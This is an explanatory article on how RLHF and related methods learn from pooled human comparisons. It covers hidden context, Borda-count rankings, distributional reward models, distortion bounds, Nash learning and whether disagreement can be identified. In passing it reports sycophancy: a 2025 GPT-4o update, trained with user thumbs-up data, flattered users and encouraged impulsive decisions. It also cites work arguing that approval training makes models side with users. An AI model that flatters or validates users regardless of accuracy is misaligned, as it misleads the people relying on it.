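# How AI Systems Infer Preferences Users Have Not Stated, and Whose Values They Then Serve

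## What are hidden preferences, and how do they enter an AI system's training?

A hidden preference is something a person wants from an AI system that the system has no record of. For example, a traveler who avoids spicy food might ask a chatbot to recommend restaurants for a visit to Mumbai without mentioning spice. A list of the city's best-known restaurants would suit most people who send that message but not this traveler, and the chatbot can't tell this from the message. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, built a benchmark from cases like this, with a language model playing the traveler. In one dialogue, the assistant asks what cuisine the traveler enjoys, and the simulated traveler truthfully replies that Indian food is a favorite, which, if anything, makes spicy food seem more suitable.

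A preference like this one, which the user holds but has not stated, is a latent preference, and the system must infer it. Tsaknakis and colleagues observe that users seldom recall or spell out everything relevant before they ask, and that they may not be aware of some of what they want.

Preferences also go missing much earlier, during training. Chatbots learn partly from many human judgments that one answer is better than another. The model that learns from these judgments usually doesn't receive the judge's identity or needs. If a thousand people judged lists of Mumbai restaurants and a hundred of them couldn't eat chili, the training set would contain a thousand judgments but no record of who couldn't eat chili. This makes the traveler's silence a bigger problem, because an assistant that knows nothing about a user has to rely on a population prior, meaning its assumptions about people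 in general or people who seem similar. It formed those assumptions partly from judgments recorded without the reasons for them.

### From comparisons to a policy

The standard way to turn such verdicts into behavior is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of merely continuing the text.
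2. They collect pairwise comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Many such choices train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is.
3. The language model writes answers to more prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model in this role the policy, because it amounts to a rule for choosing among possible answers.

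The last step also penalizes the model for drifting far from its starting version. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) explains that the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and that without the penalty the model being trained could end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores, r(A) and r(B), along a logistic curve:

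P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives a list of famous, fiery restaurants a score of 2 and a list of milder ones a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that the fiery list wins about 73 percent of comparisons. Equal scores would give 50 percent, and a difference of 2 would give 88. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1. Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the labeler picks the fiery list and 1.31 if the labeler picks the mild one.

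That 73 percent could arise in different ways. Everyone might mildly favor the fiery list and sometimes click on the other, or 73 people in a hundred might always want the fiery list and the other 27 never want it. The fitted scores would be the same in both cases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, attributes this to the standard model's assumption that all annotators share one preference mechanism. When they don't, according to the review, the estimated rewards can be biased and the resulting policy can fit its intended population badly.

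Some information is lost even before the reward model is trained. Labelers often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, and Lambert describes an early eight-point scale for doing so, but developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of each preferred answer and lowers that of each rejected one, relative to the starting model, and still uses the Bradley-Terry formula to link those probabilities to people's choices. This is simpler to run, but it doesn't help with hidden preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO has no theory of whose preferences count.

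RLHF is now only one part of how developers train a model after its initial training on text. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. AI judgments have replaced many of the human judgments, though outsiders don't know what share. According to Lambert, leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Who gives the feedback

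OpenAI's early paper on RLHF for chat-style models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), is unusually direct about whose preferences entered the training. Hired labelers compared the model's outputs. The researchers wrote the labeling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, so their preferences entered too. OpenAI's customers supplied the prompts, so the data also reflected what they found worth asking. The paper adds that these customers did not represent all users of language models, let alone everyone the models affect.

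It is harder to answer this fully for current systems. Lambert says that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and he lists as an open question whether paid labelers follow their instructions or their own values. He also reports that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

Users also contribute feedback once a system is in use. Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a choice between two answers, and it is scarce. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat tool for software developers over nine weeks and found ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent. Implicit feedback is evidence of satisfaction or preference in ordinary behavior, such as rephrasing a request or, on other kinds of platform,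 skipping a song. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for this evidence in conversation logs because asking users directly can disrupt what they are doing. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart, since a user who types "wrong, try again" is judging the answer but mainly wants a better one. Such remarks are also uncommon. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which 3.89 percent contained feedback, much of it ambiguous or incomplete.

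Even scarce feedback can change how a model behaves. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that together weakened the company's main reward signal, and says that user ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers, probably made the shift larger. A thumbs-up can mean that an answer was right or that it was pleasant to read, and the rating doesn't show which.

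### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, gave the name "hidden context" to anything that affects a person's feedback but is not available to the model learning from that feedback. They write a person's satisfaction as a utility u(a, z), where a is the answer and z is the hidden context, but the reward model's score depends on a alone.

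Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Here z is family income. Suppose that 80 percent of the users come from high-income families and would rather see something else, while the other 20 percent want the grant information. The learning algorithm receives only the pooled result, in which the grant loses four comparisons out of five. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to that single pair puts the other content ahead by ln 4, or about 1.39 points, for every student, including those who need the grant to afford college. The students answered honestly and the model fitted its data correctly, but one score had to cover two user types, meaning groups whose members share the same underlying preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove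 that when there are many answers, the scores rank them by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often an option beats the others on average.

Differences between people are the most obvious source of hidden context, and the same paper describes three more. First, the labeler may know of circumstances that the learning system can't observe. For example, preferences might depend on the day of the week in a dataset without dates. Second, developers may mix objectives. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons in which people judged helpfulness with others in which they judged harmlessness, and pooling the two hides which criterion a person used for any given choice. Third, people choose irrationally or noisily. The paper represents noise by adding a random amount to each option's utility at the moment of choice, so the same person can choose differently between the same two options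 on another day.

A developer shouldn't treat all of these sources alike, even though one framework conveniently covers them. Averaging makes sense for noise, but in the college chatbot example it hides the grant. Anonymous comparisons may not show whether the developer is dealing with noise or real differences between people, for the same reason that 73 percent could describe one hesitant public or two camps with firm, opposing views.

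The Mumbai traveler's dislike of spice can also be treated as part of z. But the traveler is still available to answer questions, while the labelers usually aren't.

### What a system might do with differences

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that RLHF wrongly treats human variation as noise rather than signal. It proposes pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems serve people whose values differ, and distinguishes three forms of it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of work available up to mid-October 2026, illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

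Overton pluralism means showing the range of reasonable views: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access. It is named after the "Overton window", the political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. This form suits advice on questions without a settled answer. But someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that choosing them badly produces false balance.

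A system with steerable pluralism adopts a view on request. If a user tells it to put access for people with limited mobility first, it should reason faithfully from that priority when it answers questions about streets. This is useful for customization, but steering by broad group labels can produce stereotypes of the people in those groups. Developers also have to decide which views they will let users steer toward.

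Under distributional pluralism, a system gives each answer as often as people in a target population hold that view. If 50 percent of a hypothetical population wants broad expansion, 30 percent wants exemptions and 20 percent wants no change, the system should give those answers in those proportions. A researcher piloting a survey needs this. It would be odd in an adviser, since each person who asked would get one randomly chosen opinion, and harmful opinions would appear as often as people hold them. Someone must also choose the target population, and it is far from clear who that should be for a general chatbot.

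Personalization, which means changing a system's behavior to suit an individual user, looks like a fourth form or perhaps a special case of steering. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a special case because a personalized model steers toward one particular user's values. Wu and Bodhwani keep the two separate. For them, personalization concerns whether a response suits one person, while pluralistic alignment concerns how a system represents or preserves many people's preferences, and success at either doesn't establish success at the other. In their hypothetical example, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other say yes. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still matches the overall 50-50 split exactly but is badly wrong about both groups. Conversely, a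 system could predict one user's wishes perfectly and still cover very little of the disagreement in the population around that user.

The disagreement is partly about labels, since the same profiles, prompts and reward models can serve both purposes. But the distinction still matters when asking whose values a system serves, because a record of satisfied users leaves out people whose preferences the system failed to infer, and it can't be used to tell whether the system treated a contested question fairly.

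### Pluralistic misalignment

A system can do well on average, or for its current user, and still serve some people's values at the expense of others'. "Pluralistic misalignment" is a convenient description of this outcome, not an established technical term. It happens in two main ways, which call for different remedies.

One is to train a single policy for everyone, as the college chatbot's makers did. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that RLHF, as developers mostly practice it, aims at average preferences, and that its supporters often call this democratic although it smooths over legitimate differences. According to the paper, developers could in principle combine feedback in ways that preserve disagreement or give minority views a place, but the commercial value of a product that scales easily and behaves consistently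 favors one coherent way of answering.

The other route is to fit the system to each user separately. That ought to solve the Pell Grant problem if the system can tell the students apart. If it infers some students' preferences more accurately than others', it will still be unfair. Fitting a system closely to a user can also make it too agreeable. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that training on human approval leads models to side with the user, so pluralism can collapse within a single conversation even if the system accommodates many views across its users. The empirical support is modest, an illustration on two models with prompts designed to put them under pressure, but it is consistent with what happened when OpenAI added user ratings to GPT-4o's training.

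## What does a system learn when it cannot see who gave the feedback?

Roughly, the system learns how often each answer beats the others when everyone's feedback is pooled. This can differ a lot from how much good the answer does. More precisely, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023 that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count.

As a formula, an answer's Borda count is:

BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ P(a preferred to b)

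Here n is the number of answers, and the sum runs over every answer b, including a itself, which counts as a tie and contributes one half. P(a preferred to b) is the share of all feedback that favors a over b, whoever gave it. The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in the 18th century.

### Why the scores follow Borda count

Training adjusts the scores until no small change to any of them would lower the loss. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raising r(a) slightly changes the loss in proportion to the gap between the comparisons the model expects a to win and those a actually wins. At the lowest loss, that gap is zero for every answer:

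Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a preferred to b)

Both sums run over b, and σ is the logistic function. The model can mispredict individual pairs, but it must match each answer's overall win rate. The left side rises with r(a), and all answers are compared against the same pool of answers, so an answer with a higher win rate must get a higher score.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to win rates pooled across people with different needs.

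The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, an even draw of pairs from the pool, and a score for each answer that can change independently of the rest. Real reward models break the last assumption because one network scores every answer, so changing its parameters moves many scores at once. As a result, every annotator can prefer one answer and the fitted model can still score the other higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can happen when rewards are linear in a fixed set of features. Training would therefore match Borda count under ideal conditions, although the learned scores also followed it closely in a small synthetic test by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

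### The college chatbot in numbers

The Pell Grant example shows that this ranking can favor the option with lower average utility. Suppose, for illustration, that seeing the grant information lowers each high-income student's utility by 1 unit, because it takes the place of something more useful, and raises each low-income student's by 10. With the same 80-20 split as before, showing the information has an average utility of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, compared with 0 for leaving it out. But showing it wins only 20 percent of comparisons, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.35, while the count for leaving it out is (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65. The chatbot therefore learns to leave it out. It would learn the same thing if the information were worth 1,000 units to each low-income student, because the comparisons would not change.

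Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count amounts to replacing each person's utility for an answer with the answer's percentile in that person's ranking, then averaging over people. A person's top answer therefore gets the same percentile whether they desperately need it or only slightly prefer it to the others.

It would be natural to blame majority rule for this, but Borda count can also overrule a majority. The same paper gives an example with three answers:

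| Answer | What it is worth to users | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60 percent of them, 0 to the rest | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 to 90 percent of them, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Everyone who gets a utility of 10 from A gets 3 from B. A beats each of the other two in 60 percent of comparisons and has by far the highest average utility. B still comes first, because it beats C 90 percent of the time and that margin counts as much as any other. Without C, A would lead B 0.55 to 0.45.

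Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favoring widely acceptable options over strongly supported ones. It can produce sensible compromises that no group strongly objects to. Critics complain that it also favors bland options over distinctive ones.

The dependence on C, the pool of answers, is more awkward because nobody chose that pool with elections in mind. A language model generates the answers, and it may produce a dozen paraphrases of one and a single version of another. Halpern and colleagues explain that such near-copies can shift the scores of unrelated answers. One proposed fix gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but developers then have to decide which answers count as similar.

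Developers can also change the voting rule without meaning to. Some collect several judgments on each pair and keep only the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. Copeland would choose A in the table, but the Pell Grant would still be left out.

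### When comparisons do recover average utility

Sometimes the ranking by Borda count and the ranking by average utility agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that they do when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, independently from one answer to the next. Labelers whose attention wanders at random fit this description. Their errors make every comparison less reliable but don't favor any particular answer, so the better answer still wins more often. (The theorem also needs a mild condition on the shape of the noise, which normal and uniform distributions satisfy.)

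The college chatbot fails the test. Including the grant information has an average utility of 1.2, but for any one student the utility is either 2.2 below that average or 8.8 above it. Leaving the information out is worth 0 to every student. Only the answer with the grant information varies in utility, and it varies because students have real differences in need.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the working conditions of paid annotators may systematically change what they reward, and that shared conditions can push many raters the same way. If tired labelers favored answers that are quick to check, for example, adding more tired labelers wouldn't cancel the error. The paper offers a framework for auditing such effects but doesn't claim to have found them in any deployed model.

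Even a better algorithm could not, in general, recover average utility from the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations choosing between answers A and B, where A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, averaging +1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, averaging −1. Both populations split 50-50, so any algorithm that uses only the choices must give the same result for both, and it will be wrong about one of them.

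That proof assumes that people always choose the option they prefer. If their choices are noisy, stronger preferences produce more consistent choices, so the data contains some information about intensity. Halpern and colleagues explain that this still isn't enough to identify the best answer reliably unless the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with the difference in utility. On a logistic curve, that chance levels off, so a huge advantage looks much like a large one. Many repeated choices from the same known person would solve the problem, and even two comparisons per person can help separate user types under suitable conditions, but anonymous single comparisons can't do either.

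Average utility is still not obviously the right target. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that counting intense preferences in full would help low-income students, but warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Under average utility, a small group that feels strongly enough about an answer could outweigh everyone else, whereas Borda count limits that group's influence. Rules designed to protect minorities, such as the population-proportional methods in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), have a different goal from both.

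### Why labelers might misreport

Under Borda count, an answer's rank depends on how it does against every rival, so a labeler can help a favorite by marking down its main competitor. In the three-answer example, A's supporters prefer B to C. If one in six of them, or a tenth of all labelers, reports preferring C instead, B's win rate against C falls from 90 to 80 percent, which ties B with A. A few more false reports put A first. In this example, that raises average utility from 2.8 to 6, but the same tactic works for people whose favorite is bad for everyone else.

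Siththaranjan and colleagues took the idea of this weakness from the literature on voting. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied it directly in RLHF in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The paper shows that two existing methods for learning from people with diverse preferences are not strategyproof, meaning that a labeler can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. With one of these methods, a single strategic labeler can, in the worst case, ruin almost all of the policy's value by claiming to care intensely about a feature of the answers that matters to no one. This claim gives the labeler's data outsized influence on the result.

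Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a fully strategyproof method with k labelers can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average utility, or 1 percent with 100 labelers. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result in voting theory. Under that theorem, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options, and either can be terrible for most people.

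The proposed compromise is to fit a separate reward model to each labeler's data and use the median of the fitted parameters, combined with cautious estimates. A labeler already on one side of the median gains nothing by exaggerating in that direction. Under added assumptions about the available policies and the data, the incentive to lie becomes small, and the policy approaches the best one as the number of labelers and comparisons grows. But the method requires knowing which labeler made each comparison, which anonymous datasets don't record.

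These results show what labelers could gain by misreporting, but they don't establish how often anyone tries. A contractor who will never use the chatbot has less reason to steer it than a user with strong political views does, but contractors may have other motives. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out that workers might misreport to gain payment as well as influence, and that systems that adjust each worker's weight over time largely assume honesty. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists incentive guarantees among the field's open problems.

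### Giving each answer a spread of scores

A single number per answer can hide disagreement, so a reward model could output a range instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues call their version distributional preference learning (DPL), which estimates how each answer's utility varies with the hidden context. This variation differs from uncertainty due to a lack of data, because an answer that people disagree about should still have a wide spread even with unlimited comparisons.

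They built two variants. The simpler one gives each answer a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (This σ is unrelated to the logistic curve above.) When a labeler prefers a to b, the loss is

−log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a random draw from a's distribution exceeds one from b's. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model expects a to win 76 percent of the time. Raising b's standard deviation to 3 lowers that to 62 percent. The second variant, the categorical one, spreads each answer's probability over ten evenly spaced scores. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that a's score comes out higher, with ties counting half.

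A single pair of answers reveals very little about the spreads, because an 80-20 split fits a small gap with narrow spreads as well as a large gap with wide ones. The evidence comes from comparing an answer with many others. If an answer wins about a fifth of the time against weak and strong answers alike, its results are hard to fit without a wide spread.

To summarize a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use a version of r-squared, a standard measure of how much variation a model explains:

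r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within answers)

A value of 1 means that the answers account for all the variation in utility. The model attributes the remainder, 1 − r², to hidden context.

The main experiment used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's mix of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. The harmlessness data consisted mostly of prompts meant to elicit bad behavior, so a reward model could infer from the prompt which standard applied. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original human labeler, it agreed with that person 63 percent of the time, similar to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators.

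They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, into several reward models. In the mean-and-variance variant, r-squared was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. In the categorical variant, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower values on the combined data show that both variants detected the hidden context added by combining the datasets, without any labels for it. The large differences between the two variants' values suggest that r-squared is more useful for comparing datasets under one variant than as an absolute measure of disagreement.

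For a practical test, the researchers collected 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. They measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher, and how often it agreed with human judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts. They also tried risk-averse scoring, which ranks an answer by the 1st percentile of its score distribution instead of the mean.

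| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, risk-averse | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, risk-averse | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

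The best version cut the rate at which the model preferred the harmful answer from 25.1 to 13.4 percent, while helpfulness accuracy fell from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. The improvement came from risk-averse scoring, which penalizes answers that score well by one standard and badly by the other. Without it, both variants that learned a distribution preferred the harmful answer more often than the standard model did.

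This was a test of reward models. Nobody trained a chatbot on the new scores, so the percentages don't estimate how often a chatbot would give harmful answers. They also don't describe today's much stronger models. The lasting finding is that hidden context can leave a detectable trace in the pattern of comparisons.

A risk-averse system would still leave out the Pell Grant information, because the worst outcome of showing it is −1, for a high-income student, and the worst outcome of leaving it out is 0. A wide spread can mean that an answer harms some people or that some people badly need it, and these call for opposite responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers inspect answers with a wide spread themselves, which seems the better use of the method in cases like this. They leave open when DPL estimates the spread correctly.

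Later researchers have often tried to represent the disagreement more fully. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train a separate reward model for each cluster of annotators, and others that fit a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the population's. Other researchers accept a single policy for everyone and study how bad it can be.

### How much average utility can be lost

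*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage by dividing the best average utility a policy could achieve if its developers knew everyone's utilities by the average utility a training method delivers. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations, assuming unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 3 means users could end up with a third of the utility they might have had.

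In the college chatbot example, suppose utilities range from 0 to 1. The grant information is worth 1 to low-income students and 0 to the others, while the alternative content is worth 0.1 to high-income students and 0 to the rest. Showing the grant information gives an average utility of 0.2 and leaving it out gives 0.08, so a chatbot that leaves it out has a ratio of 2.5.

The bounds depend on how reliably people choose what they prefer. Gölz and colleagues assume each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, with that user's utilities multiplied by a number β. A higher β means more reliable choices. If people would pick the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1 percent of the time, β is about 4.6.

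More reliable choices make the worst case worse. At β = 4.6, high-income students barely mind seeing the grant information, so they choose it 39 percent of the time, while low-income students choose it 99 percent of the time. Overall, it wins about 51 percent of comparisons, because noisy choices carry some information about how strong each preference is. As β grows and choices become more reliable, mild preferences produce choices as consistent as strong ones, and the grant information goes back to losing four comparisons out of five.

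The table below gives the main results for large β. The last column covers the usual RLHF setup, where a limit keeps the policy close to its starting version. It compares the policy with the best one allowed under the same limit.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, at most on the order of β² | Can grow exponentially with β |
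| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per user | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The exact bound for Nash learning is (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)). At β = 4.6, this is about 2.34, so users get at least 43 percent of the best achievable average utility. Without a limit on drift, the upper bound for RLHF is the square of that number, about 5.5, which guarantees users only 18 percent.

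No method can do better than the last row of the table, because some populations produce uninformative data. Suppose that 2.3 percent of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each of the other answers and nothing from the special one. At β = 4.6, users' choices between any two answers then split 50-50 overall. The special answer has about 2.34 times the average utility of the others, but no method can identify it from these comparisons. This is a more extreme version of the Pell Grant problem, with a few people in great need and many who are almost indifferent.

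RLHF's exponential bound has a different cause. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, answer C appears in most comparisons, but the starting model almost never writes it. The scores of A and B therefore depend mainly on how each does against C. Most people like C best and A second, while a tiny minority likes only B. That minority is just large enough for B to beat C slightly more often than A does, so B gets the higher score. The limit on drift rules out switching to C, so RLHF picks B over A, even though A has far higher average utility. If developers also pair answers in a correlated way, no bound in terms of β holds.

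This example requires a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model tends to write. If the two match, the exponential result doesn't apply, and the known lower bound for RLHF is only about β. Gölz and colleagues leave the true figure open. All of these numbers describe worst cases, so developers can't use them to estimate how much utility an ordinary RLHF model loses. They also apply beyond training. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to many users' votes, so its top model could in principle be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one.

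### How Nash learning works

Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score and treats training as a game between two policies that answer the same prompt. A policy's payoff is the margin by which people prefer its answers. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can increase its payoff by changing on its own. If each policy gives one answer at a time, the resulting policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, as *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) also notes.

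In the three-answer example, Nash learning always chooses A because A beats both other answers. Sometimes no answer beats all the others. A majority may prefer A to B, another majority B to C, and a third C to A, even if each person's preferences are consistent. If each answer gets a single score, the scores cannot match all three majorities. Nash learning can instead give each answer some probability of being chosen, which Halpern and colleagues regard as a way of recording the unresolved disagreement.

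The distortion bound follows from the Nash policy's win rate. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, a policy with much lower average utility would win less often than that. RLHF lacks this guarantee because it evaluates answers only against the pool as a whole.

Even so, when students choose reliably, Nash learning would leave out the Pell Grant information because it loses 80 percent of its comparisons. The method guarantees the best worst case for average utility across the population, but this guarantee does not extend to individual groups.

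Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to groups. Their algorithm takes a list of possibly overlapping groups and learns a policy that can answer members of different groups differently. As data accumulates, it approaches the same optimal bound for every listed group at once. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favorite answer, and the limit on drift allows the policy to give it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

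They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, which they used to simulate one comparison per person. The six groups included everyone and subsets defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. With it, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for serving the four coffees equally often, with no training. Compared with no training, the methods that learned one policy for the whole population raised average utility but lowered it for several groups. Coffee ratings are very different from college advice, however, and the researchers chose the groups by judgment after looking at a reserved part of the data.

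The algorithm has to know each person's groups both during training and in use. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that groups unrelated to people's preferences can't improve the worst-case bound. For the college chatbot, family income would be an ideal grouping, but the comparisons don't record it. Its developers would have to ask students for it or infer it from their choices.

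## When can different kinds of users be told apart from their choices?

The college chatbot's developers may be able to tell the two kinds of student apart from their choices alone, without asking about family income, but this depends on the kind of feedback they collect. Collecting more of the same kind may not help. If two different populations would produce exactly the same data, no algorithm can tell them apart, however large the dataset. A quantity is identifiable from a kind of data if enough of that data would determine it.

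Suppose a company shows thousands of anonymous people a list of fiery restaurants and a list of mild ones, and makes each person pick one. Each list wins half the time. At least three very different populations could produce this result:

- Everyone wavers. Each person is willing to pick a list, but which one they pick is a matter of chance and could change tomorrow.
- There are two camps. Half the people always pick the fiery list and half always pick the mild one.
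- Nobody wants to choose. Everyone would skip the question if they could, but the form requires a click, so they click at random.

The company can average over people who waver, but it should give the two camps different lists. If nobody wants to choose, it probably needs to ask a better question. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't show which of these populations the company has. For any two of them, every test based only on such choices will misidentify one at least half the time.

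### What each kind of data reveals

Saravanan and colleagues score a person's response to a comparison as +1 if they prefer the first answer, −1 if they prefer the second, and 0 if they would rather choose neither, perhaps because the answers seem tied or impossible to compare. If one person answered the same question many times, m would be the average of their scores.

- The average direction, μ, is the mean of m across people. (This μ is unrelated to the one in distributional preference learning.)
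- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m across people. It is 0 if everyone has the same tendencies, even if their individual answers vary, and 1 if half the people always prefer one answer and half always prefer the other.
- The non-binary share, α, is how often people would give a 0 if the form allowed it.

Anonymous forced choices reveal only μ. The first answer wins a share (1 + μ)/2 of the time, provided that people who would rather not choose click on each answer equally often. The other two numbers can take any values that satisfy

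α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For the college chatbot, students choose the grant information in 20 percent of comparisons, so μ is −0.6. Persistent disagreement, τ, could then be anything from 0 to 0.64, and the non-binary share anything from 0 to 0.4. The students are in fact split into two firm camps, which gives the highest possible τ. But the same 80-20 split would appear if no student wanted the grant information, with 60 percent wanting the other content and 40 percent having no preference and clicking at random.

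To determine all three numbers, a dataset needs both repeat answers from the same person, which reveal τ, and a button for skipping the question, which reveals α.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeated questions work because people with firm views agree with themselves. Take two forced choices, Y and Y′, each scored +1 or −1. Their product is 1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so

P(Y and Y′ differ) = (1 − average of Y × Y′) / 2

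If the choices come from two people picked at random, they are independent, and the average product is μ². If they come from the same person, the average product for that person is m². Across people, m² averages μ² + τ, because a variance is the average square minus the square of the average. This gives:

- disagreement between different people = (1 − μ²) / 2
- disagreement of a person with themselves = (1 − μ² − τ) / 2

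Subtracting the second line from the first leaves τ/2. Persistent disagreement is therefore twice the gap between how often people disagree with each other and how often they disagree with themselves. In the restaurant example, the rule gives:

| Population | Two people disagree | A person disagrees with themselves | τ | Share who would skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
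| Two camps | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Nobody wants to choose | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |

Asking people the same question twice shows whether they belong to two firm camps. In the college example, two random students disagree 32 percent of the time. If the students belong to firm camps, none of them ever contradicts their own earlier choice. If instead every student picks the grant information one time in five, students also contradict themselves 32 percent of the time. Telling people who waver from people who don't want to choose requires a skip button.

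The derivation assumes that, given a person's tendencies, their second answer is independent of their first. People who remember their first answer and stick to it would break this assumption, and their uncertainty would look like a firm preference. A high τ doesn't prove that people's values differ. Saravanan and colleagues point out that τ also picks up stable differences unrelated to values, such as annotators reading the instructions differently. For the college chatbot, a high τ would show that students differ in some lasting way, but not that the difference is family income.

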